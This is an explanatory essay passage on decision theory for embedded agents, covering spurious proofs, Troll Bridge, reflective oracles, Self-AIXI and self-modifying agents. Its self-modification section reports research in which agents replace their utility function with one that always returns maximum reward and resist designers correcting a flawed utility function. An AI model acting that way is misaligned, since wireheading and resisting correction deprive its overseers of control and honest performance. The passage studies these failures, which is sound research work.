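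In the five-and-ten problem, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 if the first value it tests for the $10 note is lower than both $5 and the first value it tests for the $5 note. For example, an agent that first tests whether the $10 note brings $0 and whether the $5 note brings $5 will take the $5. If it first tests whether the $10 note brings $10, it takes the $10. The spurious argument also requires the agent to have correct knowledge of its own search order.

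Someone else can exploit this weakness. The agent in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that some action is best. A malicious helper can give it a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a remedy, which Vladimir Slepnev wrote up in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether a proof exists that it won't take a given act. If one does, it takes that act at once. This is called "playing chicken with the universe". If the axioms proved that the agent would leave the $10 note, the agent would take it, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms prove only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent can't get a spurious value for an option by first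 proving that it won't take it. In a similar example from Demski and Garrabrant, nobody can draw an accurate map of an unfinished road if the builders will look at the map and build something else.

Slepnev showed that an agent with this rule takes one box in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. The agent can prove from the world's source code that taking one box brings $1,000,000 and taking both brings $1,000. It can't also prove that taking one box brings, say, $42. If it could, it could prove that it doesn't take one box, and under the rule it would then take one box immediately.

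Benson-Tilsen observes that an agent following the rule seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. But for agents of this kind, no weaker precaution is guaranteed to work. The only safe order of search starts by testing, for every act, whether it brings the best possible outcome. This amounts to playing chicken, because a proof that the agent won't take an act would make that act appear to bring the best possible outcome.

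The rule also protects an agent only from proofs about the program it actually runs. Suppose a machine believes that it runs A1, a simple program that always takes the $10, but it actually runs A2, which plays chicken. A2 reads A1's code, proves that A1 never takes the $5, and therefore takes the $5. This doesn't contradict the proof, which was about A1. The machine ends up $5 poorer because it played chicken while mistaken about its own algorithm.

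*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example of the same weakness. A program always outputs "Low", although "High" would give the best outcome and "Medium" the second best. A method that searches first for proofs about the best outcomes can prove that this program never outputs "Medium". From this it can prove that "Medium" would give the best outcome, and so it may recommend "Medium" over "High".

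### Occasional random acts

Another way to stop an agent from being certain of its acts is to make it choose at random now and then, as the designers of the cliff-walking programs did. Every option then has a positive probability, and an agent that faces similar problems often enough can learn from experience what each option leads to. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration and add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from it about ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is close to playing chicken.

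However, a random act happens after the decision. If the agent decides to take the $5 and a random number makes it take the $10 instead, it learns what follows when it doesn't do as it decided. This matters if anyone is responding to how the agent decides, but not with notes on a table, because the $10 note is worth $10 however the agent comes to take it.

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Suppose the job pays $500 a week and the agent could steal goods worth $200. If it uses a random number to decide whether to steal, the interviewer can't foresee the theft and hires it. The agent's records then show $700 for weeks with a theft and $500 for honest weeks. If it concludes that it should steal every week, the interviewer will see this and won't hire it, so it will get nothing.

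A reader of Slepnev's post suggested using the randomness only in the agent's reasoning, not in its behaviour. The agent would suppose that somebody might have replaced each copy of its program with one that acts at random. The reply was that this works only if the copies are replaced together, which isn't realistic when they belong to separate players.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent is certain that its program takes both boxes, but imagines that its own copy and the predictor's copy each have an independent 1 per cent chance of having been replaced by the random program. If it supposes that it takes one box, it concludes that its own copy has been replaced. The predictor's copy probably hasn't been, so the chance that she predicted one box is only 0.5 per cent. Taking one box is then worth $5,000 and taking both is worth $6,000, so the agent takes both. If the copies were always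 replaced together, the agent would expect the million whenever it supposed that it took one box.

In the Troll Bridge problem, which is based on results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for wading through a stream instead. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. Bad reasons include crossing because of a random number and crossing because the agent was certain that it wouldn't, as it would if it played chicken.

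An agent that learns only by trial and error may do well or badly here. If it starts out expecting to do well by crossing, it crosses on purpose, gets 10 points, and keeps crossing. If it starts out expecting the worst, it crosses only at random, and the troll blows up the bridge every time. Its records are accurate but cover only random crossings, and it wrongly uses them to predict what would happen if it crossed on purpose.

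Starting out optimistic doesn't protect an agent that also reasons by proof. Suppose it had a proof that it would lose 10 points by crossing the bridge. It knows that it would lose nothing by taking the stream, so it wouldn't choose to cross. If it crossed anyway, it would be because of a random number or the rule about certainty, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore guarantee that crossing is bad, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that it is. An agent may cross safely a thousand times, then discover this argument and stop.

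If the agent just thought that the bridge would blow up with probability e, it would value crossing at

10(1 − e) − 10e = 10 − 20e

and would cross whenever e was below one half. But once it has the proof, it expects the explosion with certainty. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion cost only a millionth of a point.

Refusing to cross is defensible for an agent that relies only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its reason for refusing is strange. It treats crossing as a symptom of a fault in itself, much as an evidential agent treats smoking as a symptom of the lesion. A chess player considering an unusual move works out where it leads before judging whether it is mad. She doesn't assume from the start that she would have to be mad to make it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. The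 agent can't simply stop playing chicken, because spurious proofs like the one about the $10 note would then return.

### Supposing different source code

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* starts with a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes act X. Later it runs A on the same observations and confirms that A outputs X. The robot wants to keep believing it could have taken Y, but A's output on those observations is a mathematical fact, so a world in which A outputs Y is incoherent.

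One of Taylor's alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. While the robot is deliberating, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask what follows from each possible act. Once it knows, the question about the other act has no answer. Taylor once held this view but saw a drawback in it. An onlooker who has already worked out the robot's act can't ask the questions the robot asked, which makes it hard to judge whether the robot chose well. The robot still risks a spurious proof if it becomes sure of its act too early.

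Taylor prefers to say that the robot's source code depends on its policy, meaning everything it would do in every situation it might meet. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been different too, say B. It would also have seen B when it looked at its code, because its programmers would have written B. A proof that A takes the $5 is then harmless. When the robot considers taking the $10, it supposes that it isn't running A, so the proof doesn't apply and the robot doesn't need to play chicken.

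On this account, an agent that considers a different act also considers a different self-ascription. Unlike Taylor's proposal, Psy-Kosh's formula prevents an agent from choosing as if it could turn itself into another program, because it keeps the self-ascription fixed.

In the discussion of Taylor's proposal, a critic asked what the world would be like if the agent had the other code. Suppose it has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10 while going right pays $5. If it supposes that it goes right this time, it must suppose that its programmers gave it some odd exception to its usual behaviour. Programmers who would do that may live in an unusual world. If the agent thinks that going right pays $100 in a tenth of such worlds and $5 in the rest, it values going right at

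0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = $14.50

It therefore goes right and gets $5. The reply was that it is even harder to imagine that a program built to get the most money would go right when left pays more, so someone who pictures the agent going right should suppose that it isn't purely a money-maximiser. That seems to describe the imagined world correctly, but an agent choosing between $5 and $10 doesn't need to know who would have built it in that world.

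The agent could instead imagine a program like its own except for this one choice. That would keep the rest of the world nearly the same and give sensible values for the two paths. But a troll could punish crossing that resulted from a special exception, just as it punishes random crossing. Taylor accepts that the approach needs more work. The argument for continuing is that a theory of coherent worlds with different code at least seems possible, whereas reasoning about incoherent worlds must eventually run into contradictions.

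### Whether uncertainty about oneself is enough

Real agents can't be certain of their code or their hardware, so one might hope that the five-and-ten problem never arises for them. A reader of the *Embedded Agency* posts asked how Emmy could know her source code perfectly, or even be sure that she was a computing device. The reader argued that such certainty would be dogmatic, and that without it she has a reason to keep looking until she finds that the $10 note brings $10. The detail of her self-model is also limited, because a complete model of the world would include Emmy and therefore the model itself. Another reader pointed out that a fractal contains exact copies of itself, but was told that this takes infinite detail and computers have finite memory.

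Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty solves the problem. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of its situation can still apply the spurious reasoning to that likely case. Uncertainty about hardware removes the division by zero but may put a misleading number in its place, as it did for the agent that took $1 instead of $100 because it associated the $100 with cosmic-ray damage. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* adds that if such an agent took the better option, it would pay a large sum to be reset.

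Whether uncertainty helps depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Suppose it could take the $10 in two ways. It might decide to, with probability d, or a fault might make it do so, with probability f, and the fault would cost $50 to repair. The $10 note is then worth

10 − 50 × f / (d + f)

| How likely a deliberate choice of the $10 is, compared with a fault | Value of the $10 note |
|---|---|
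| Impossible | −$40.00 |
| Equally likely | −$15.00 |
| 9 times as likely | $5.00 |
| 99 times as likely | $9.50 |

The agent prefers the $10 only if it thinks a deliberate choice is more than nine times as likely as a fault. The fault rate alone makes no difference. If d is zero, the note is worth −$40 whether faults happen once in a thousand decisions or once in a billion. Uncertainty about hardware hides the problem, because the agent gets a definite value for taking the note through a fault, not for choosing it deliberately. Uncertainty about what it will decide solves the problem for as long as that uncertainty lasts, which may not be long if the agent can predict itself.

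Uncertainty about which algorithm it runs can also help an agent. If it assigns a 10 per cent probability to running a different program that would take the $10 for good reasons, its d is large enough unless faults are very common. The agent learns the value of taking the $10 from what would happen if the other program took it. This is reliable when choosing between banknotes on a table, but may not be in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might treat the two programs differently.

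Replacing proof with probability does seem to help with a related difficulty. An agent may want to trust that its later self will act well, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle if it has to prove this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and sketch first results for such agents. But the agent at the troll's bridge still refuses to cross when it uses probabilities, because it becomes certain of whatever it can prove.

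### Whether a deliberating agent should predict itself at all

Some philosophers think that an agent can't have probabilities for its options while it is choosing among them. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of decision should contain no such probabilities, and Isaac Levi defended the same view under the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. If they are right, the calculation that ended in 0/0 went wrong at the start by assigning a probability to taking the $10. The advice that Paul should be 8.6 per cent inclined to press the psychopath button made the same mistake, at least if we read that figure as a probability.

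One of their arguments relies on a common view that having a probability for an event means being willing to bet on it at certain odds. Suppose a stranger asks for $1 and promises the agent $20 if it takes the $5 note. The agent accepts, takes the $5, and ends up with $24 instead of $10. It would have accepted no matter what it had expected to do, so we can't infer a probability from its bet. They also argue that an agent has no use for probabilities of its own choices, because it compares its options by what they would bring, not by how likely it is to choose them.

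Levi had a further argument, close to the five-and-ten problem. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally, it gives probability zero to every inferior option. But an agent can't regard an option as open if it is certain that it won't choose that option. Only the best options would be left, and the standards of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that the betting argument relies on a poor way of measuring belief. This seems right. A hot thermometer put into a thimble of water will give a wrong reading, but the water still had a temperature. Joyce also argued that people need beliefs about their own decisions to decide deliberately, and that these beliefs are odd because they make themselves true. In the same year, Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the arguments about betting and usefulness and concluded that deliberation need not exclude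 self-prediction. Alan Hájek considered a wider range of arguments in "Deliberation Welcomes Prediction" (2016) and came to a similar conclusion.

The argument from uselessness is weakest when an agent may be faulty. If the trading program predicts that it is about to sell everything, it can use that prediction as a reason to stop for a check, even if it describes this as a prediction about programs like itself. Levi's argument is stronger, but it applies only when the agent is certain what it will do. An agent that thinks there is a 1 per cent chance it will take the $10 note can still regard that option as open and find out what it is worth.

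Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs also need a restriction. The agent that proves it will take the $5 acquires such a belief before it has soundly compared the two notes, whereas someone who decides to take the $10 comes to believe that she will take it only after comparing them.

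## Formal models of agents that predict or change their own policy

The agent whose proof led it to take the $5 note had its own source code. An agent without its source code would have to learn about itself from its past actions. It could assign a probability to each policy it might be following, then raise the probabilities of those that predicted its actions well. This works only if its actual policy is among those it considers, and for a powerful agent it usually isn't.

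### Why an agent is usually missing from its own hypotheses

Suppose two programs play a game and each has the other's source code. Each tries to choose its best reply by running the other to see what it does. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, so neither ever makes a move. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by considering what his opponent thinks he thinks. An agent that tries to predict itself by running its own code has the same problem, even with no opponent.

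Learning from experience avoids the endless simulation, but a predictor that succeeds with every computable sequence can't itself be computable. Suppose a program could learn to predict any sequence of 0s and 1s that a program can produce. A second program could run the first and output the opposite of each bit it predicts, so the first program would get every bit wrong.

A similar gap affects AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment in a very broad class. An environment whose shortest description is K bits long gets a weight of 2^−K, so simple environments count for more. AIXI updates these weights as it observes the world, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. The class includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approach from below, by raising its estimates and never lowering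 them. AIXI's predictions meet this condition but its choices don't, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players whose beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give the true hypothesis a probability above zero. However small that probability is, the players' predictions converge on the correct ones along the history they experience. If the true hypothesis starts with probability w, the total prediction error has an upper bound proportional to log(1/w). Lowering w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles this bound, but there is no bound if w is zero.

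Some small sets of hypotheses contain a grain of truth. One example, for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the set of all strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player that expects its opponent to use one of these strategies always has a best reply in the same set. For example, if it thinks the opponent will very probably start defecting in round 20, it may do best to start just before then. But this set works for one known game and leaves out nearly everything a player might do.

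With a larger set of hypotheses, adding whatever is missing may not be enough. Adding the first player's best strategy to the second player's hypotheses changes the second player's beliefs, and may change its best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from the first player's hypotheses, and adding it there changes the first player's beliefs in turn. A single agent that adds its own policy to its self-model can have the same problem, because what it expects to do later affects what it should do now. It needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies for agents that use that set.

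### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues supplied the main tool for building such a set, the reflective oracle. A halting oracle, like the one in Benson-Tilsen's model, can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult that oracle. Answering questions about those programs requires a stronger oracle, and answering questions about programs that consult the stronger oracle requires one stronger still. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy because it can answer questions about programs that consult it.

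Each question has the form "Is the probability that program T outputs A greater than p?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

Consider a program that tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. It asks the oracle whether it will output A with probability greater than one half, then outputs B if the answer is yes and A if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, because yes would make the program certain to output B and no would make it certain to output A. If the oracle instead answers yes with probability y, the program outputs A with probability 1 − y. The oracle avoids a contradiction only if this is exactly one half, so it must answer by tossing a fair coin.

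The coin isn't always fair. If the program instead queries the oracle about whether it will output A with probability greater than 0.7, then 1 − y must equal 0.7, so the oracle answers yes 30 per cent of the time and the program outputs A 70 per cent of the time. By querying different values of p, a program can estimate its own probabilities to any precision, since each answer halves the remaining range. But it can't get an exact prediction of its next output and then output something else.

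The two programs that simulated each other can instead query the oracle about each other. Suppose they play matching pennies, in which each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each program maximizes only its chance of winning the current round, the oracle's answers make each show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

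A reflective oracle must also answer queries about programs that never produce an output. It answers as though the missing probability were spread over the possible outputs. If a program runs for ever regardless of the oracle's answers, the oracle may consistently assign a 90 per cent chance to an output that will never come. Its answers are therefore complete, but an agent cannot learn anything from them about a part of itself that has got stuck.

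The first proof that reflective oracles exist did not show how to compute one. In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved that some of them are computable in the limit, which means that a program can keep revising its answers until each one is right, but it never indicates that an answer is final.

In a game, every player has to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of one mind. This assumption is easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. Even then, the agent has an infallible source of information about its own program, which no physical machine has.

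### Predicting the next move instead of planning it

AIXI plans all its future moves before it makes the first. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which plans only the present move and predicts the rest. It keeps two weighted averages, one over the environments it might be in, written ξ, and one over the policies it might be following, written ζ. After a history h of acts and observations, it takes

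argmax over a of E[future reward | h, a now, moves predicted by ζ afterwards]

with ξ predicting how the environment responds. The second average is the agent's self-model. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes, the agent updates it according to how accurately each candidate policy has predicted the agent's own actions.

Suppose a delivery robot can collect a nearby parcel worth 6 points, or drive to a locked store, unlock the door and collect a parcel worth 10. Its self-model assigns probability p to it unlocking the door. Going to the store is then worth 10p, so the robot goes only if p is above 0.6. It treats its later self much as Professor Procrastinate did when he decided whether to review the book, but it has no weakness of will. At the door, it compares 10 points with nothing and unlocks the door. Each time this happens, p rises, so the robot's predictions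 come to include the good choices it will make later, which leads to the same result that planning ahead would have given.

If p starts at 0.5, however, the robot collects the nearby parcel every time. It therefore never reaches the door and, unless it can generalise from its other decisions, never learns that it would have unlocked the door. Its self-model may be accurate about everything it does but wrong about what it would do at the store.

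Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's in the long run, but their argument needed strong assumptions. One was that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the set of policies it considers, but they didn't construct such a set. Another was a condition on histories that the agent's own policy doesn't produce. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody had shown this condition to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

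A reflective oracle solves the problem of Self-AIXI's policy being missing from the set of policies it considers. Take the set of all policies that a program with a given reflective oracle can compute. This set includes a policy, ζ, that gives weight to every policy in the set. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each move, using ζ to predict the later moves. It can then pick the best move, with the oracle breaking ties at random. The Self-AIXI policy based on ζ is therefore in the set. In a second version, the environments can also consult the oracle. Self-AIXI can thus be one of its own hypotheses without contradiction, and its predictions converge along the history it experiences. The example of the robot that never visits the store shows why this doesn't guarantee good choices.

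*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) deals with this by adding random moves, like those of the cliff-walking programs. Suppose the robot picks between its two options at random in a tenth of its decisions, so it takes the option it prefers 95 per cent of the time. It will sometimes reach the store by chance and will then unlock the door 95 per cent of the time. As it learns this, p approaches 0.95 and the value of a trip to the store approaches 9.5 points, so the robot starts going there on purpose. Kim and Lee prove, without the technical condition, that a version of Self-AIXI with random moves eventually comes close to the best possible performance. How close depends on how often it moves at random. The proof still assumes that the agent's true policy is among its hypotheses.

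Kim and Lee also describe an agent called AIQI, which directly predicts how much reward will follow each act, without separate models of its policy or its environment. These predictions depend on what it will do later, so AIQI needs a grain of truth as well. It can also learn about the wrong agent, a misidentification that requires no fault in the hardware or the calculation. If the history it learns from came from another policy, it eventually chooses the act that would be best if that other policy made all the later moves. For example, a robot trained on the records of a driver who never unlocked the store would stay away from the store, even though the robot would have unlocked the door itself.

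### Whether the present move is evidence about later ones

Before predicting its later moves, Self-AIXI could update its self-model on the move it is considering. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one equation in the original paper leaves out this update, and they think the omission was a mistake. Self-AIXI is an evidential agent if it makes the update, but would be a causal agent with respect to its present move if it did not.

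Suppose the delivery robot's self-model gives equal weight to two policies. The diligent policy goes to the store 90 per cent of the time and always unlocks the door, while the lazy one goes 10 per cent of the time and never unlocks it. If the robot updates on going to the store, it gives the diligent policy a probability of 0.9 and values the trip at 9 points. If it doesn't update, it values the trip at 5 points and collects the nearby parcel, worth 6 points, instead. The evidential version, which updates, does better here because the robot really would unlock the door. But if its self-model wrongly linked going to the store with leaving the door locked, updating would make it too pessimistic about the trip.

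This evidence is about the agent's own future behaviour. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it infers nothing from its own move about what other agents will do, and it would defect against its twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

### One model for the agent and its world

The alternative is to predict acts and observations with a single model. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI, called joint AIXI, that treats its acts as part of one sequence produced by the same laws as everything else. This seems the most direct way to make AIXI an embedded agent, but the agent's choices are again harder to compute than any sequence it considers. Wyeth and Hutter found few useful guarantees about what the acts would look like, so they analysed the worst case,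 as if an adversary had chosen them. They show that joint AIXI fails to learn from some such sequences.

Meulemans and colleagues also use a single model. Their agents assign probabilities to whole "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. The paper supplies the missing grain of truth by ensuring that the agent's own universe can be among its hypotheses. It does this with either an extension of reflective oracles or a universal predictor that can make consistent predictions about programs that use it.

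In such a model, an agent can treat its own act as evidence about other agents. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent considers two universes equally likely, one where both players always cooperate and one where both always defect. If it supposes that it cooperates, it infers that it is in the first universe and expects 3. If it supposes that it defects, it infers that it is in the second and expects 1, so it cooperates. A causal version of the agent updates its beliefs about the universe on its observations but not on its acts. It therefore gives the other player an even chance of cooperating whatever it does. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects.

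Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential version partly because it can cooperate in this way and partly because today's large predictive models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. They assume that every possible history has nonzero probability, so that their agent never divides by zero as the agent with the two banknotes did. They observe that including a universe in which everything happens at random is enough to ensure this.

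This gives every act a value, but the value may not be sensible. Suppose that the agent above also gives a small probability to such a random universe, and that both players cooperate in the first round. This rules out the universe in which both always defect, so the agent could now defect only in the random universe, where the other player's move is a coin toss. Defecting is therefore worth (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points in the next round. Cooperating is worth very slightly less than 3, because the agent might be in the random universe even if it cooperates. If the agent cares only about that round, learning that both players cooperate removes its reason to cooperate, and it defects.

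An agent with a broader set of hypotheses could also consider universes in which both players run the same program, without yet knowing what that program will do. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will give these universes meaningful probability, since describing one program and a copy of it takes fewer bits than describing two unrelated programs. They prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other. This suggests where an agent could get the beliefs about logical dependence that Yudkowsky and Soares had to take as given, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are right about a particular opponent. In their main convergence result, each agent ends up acting nearly optimally by its own beliefs, and they need further conditions to show that these beliefs reflect how similar the agents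 really are.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

The agents described so far follow a single policy, even if they learn while following it. An agent that can reprogram itself may decide well now but switch to a different policy for later decisions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by giving each act two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can select only policies that have names. Not every policy can have a name, because each policy includes choices among the named policies, so there are always more policies than names.

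One example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function, by typing a command, with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates future outcomes.

Everitt and colleagues call an agent *hedonistic* if it judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then. They prove that for such an agent, switching to a utility function that gives every outcome the highest possible value is always an optimal policy. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its future moves as if it would still follow its present policy. They prove that self-modification does not change the value this agent expects, so it is indifferent between leaving itself alone and, for example, damaging its own circuits.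 A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that its future moves will come from whatever policy it selects now.

Suppose the program earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying. It multiplies the value of each later step by a further 0.9, so its expected total is at most 10.

| Type of agent | Expected value of keeping its utility function | Expected value of switching |
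|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Switching is worth 1.5 under the original utility function, with 0.6 coming from the present move, which the program still chooses well, and 0.9 from all the careless moves after it. Only the realistic agent values switching correctly.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but it won't select a successor that chooses worse, because that would be a suboptimal choice and its first policy is assumed to be optimal. They describe the realistic agent's good performance as nearly tautological.

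The result assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do to its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues say that future work should replace this assumption with an ability to learn the effects. The theorem also covers only histories that the agent's own choices produce. It does not rule out that a successor policy may behave badly if a post-decision process makes the agent perform an act it would never choose.

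Realistic agents also resist designers who want to correct a badly specified utility function. They may rewrite themselves so that they never explore, since random moves usually lower their expected utility. Kim and Lee's version of Self-AIXI relies on such moves to learn what it would do in situations it normally avoids, so a realistic agent that can rewrite itself might remove the mechanism that keeps its self-model accurate.

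### When the agent's choices are slightly wrong

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption that the first policy is optimal. They consider an agent whose choice may be worse than the best one by up to ε, measured in total discounted value. If it can't modify itself and stays within this limit in every situation, it never loses more than ε. If it can modify itself and the limit applies only to its first choice, the expected loss by step t can be as large as

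min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

where γ is the discount factor, such as the 0.9 in the chess example, and 1/(1 − γ) is the most there is to lose.

This happens because the agent discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) × δ when it makes its first choice. A successor that will do serious damage much later can therefore be within ε of the best choice now. Tětek and colleagues show that the limit is nearly exact, because some agents come within a factor of γ of it.

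The paper also studies agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong knowledge. Either the agent's utility function or its probabilities for what it will observe may be off by ε at each step. The table uses γ = 0.9, so the greatest possible loss is 10, and sets ε to 0.01 for all three kinds of error.

| Steps after the first choice | Slightly wrong choice | Slightly wrong utility function | Slightly wrong probabilities |
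|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 50 | 1.94 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 66 or more | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

The limits on losses from wrong knowledge start higher but don't grow, because an agent that optimises perfectly won't select a successor it believes is worse, and its beliefs are nearly correct. An agent that makes a slightly wrong choice can eventually lose everything. Making the first choice more accurate delays this but doesn't prevent it. With these figures, halving ε delays it by fewer than seven steps.

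An agent that is wrong about what its successor will do seems to belong in the first column, although the error is in its knowledge. Tětek and colleagues allow the agent to be wrong about the world but assume that it knows which policy each name stands for. If the agent mistakes a bad policy for a good one, the new policy need not be optimal by anyone's beliefs, and there is no reason to expect that policy to choose its own successor any better.

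These are worst-case limits, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will decline this far. Someone who discounts the future as steeply as the agent does has little reason to worry, since the whole decline lowers discounted value by at most ε, as measured from the first step. The result matters more to designers who care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

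The agent in this model doesn't need to know how large its errors are. If it did know, it might be more careful, perhaps choosing modifications that would do little harm if it had misjudged them, as SilasBarta's agent would. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether knowing ε would make the agent more reluctant to modify itself. They caution that it might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

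## How accurately people and language models describe their own decisions

The four views require different kinds of self-knowledge. An agent that takes its algorithm as known needs a correct description of it. Psy-Kosh's agent needs a list of candidate algorithms and a sensible probability for each, and SilasBarta's agent needs to know how its attempts tend to go wrong. An agent that chooses only among decisions needs less, but must still know what it has decided. For decades, psychologists have tested how well people describe their own decisions, and researchers now run similar tests on large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots.

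### Influences that people leave out

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which psychologists changed one feature of a situation, measured the effect on people's behaviour, and asked them why they had behaved as they did. In one of these, by Nisbett and Schachter, volunteers swallowed a pill with no active ingredient and then took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. The experimenters told one group that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are the usual effects of a shock. They told the others to expect unrelated effects such as itching and numb feet (Kozuch and Nichols, 2011, *Awareness of Unawareness*). The experimenters expected the first group to blame the pill for its symptoms and so mind the shocks less, and that group accepted four times as much current as the others.

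The experimenters then asked people in the first group why they had taken more shock than average. A typical answer was that they had built radios as teenagers and might have got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. After hearing the hypothesis, most found it interesting and thought many people would reason like that, but said they hadn't themselves.

The sample is small, and the interviews were unpublished before the review. The volunteers might also have been right that they hadn't reasoned about the pill, if it affected them in some other way. Nisbett and Wilson answer that the information about the pill caused the difference, whatever the process was, and people's explanations didn't mention it.

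They propose that people explain their own behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, as they would for anyone else's. In another of their studies, students read a passage from a novel, with or without a description of a messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected them, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the effect. Students who hadn't read it gave almost the same answer when asked to predict its effect. Errors like these are systematic, so a second opinion helps as little as the treasurer's like-minded colleague did.

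Nisbett and Wilson mention several weaknesses in their evidence. They looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The studies also couldn't show that people would be inaccurate if told beforehand to pay attention to how they were thinking.

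### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers draws a stronger conclusion from such research. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, he argues that people use the same mental faculty to work out their own thoughts and other people's. In his view, they have some extra evidence about themselves, such as inner speech and mental images, but they still have to interpret it.

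Carruthers's main example is experiments in which students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. If the experimenter makes them feel they have little choice, they report the same opinion afterwards as before. If they believe they chose freely, they report much weaker opposition, or even support. Carruthers doubts that they have changed their minds. He thinks they pick the answer that makes writing the essay seem less bad, then take their own answer as sincere. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

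Some philosophers reply that people interpret themselves in cases like this but have direct access to their thoughts in others. Carruthers objects that nobody has explained when people use each method. A commenter on his essay raised a different problem. If I learn what I believe from my inner speech, I need some reason to think that it matches my beliefs, and it is hard to see how I could have checked this without another way of knowing them. The machine that had to read its log with the processor it doubted had a similar problem.

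Carruthers also suggests why people don't notice that they are interpreting. Listeners may consider other readings when someone else says something ambiguous, but they accept the first reading of their own speech, because the faculty that interprets both works on the assumption that people are always right about what they are thinking. This could explain how an agent can misidentify its algorithm without noticing.

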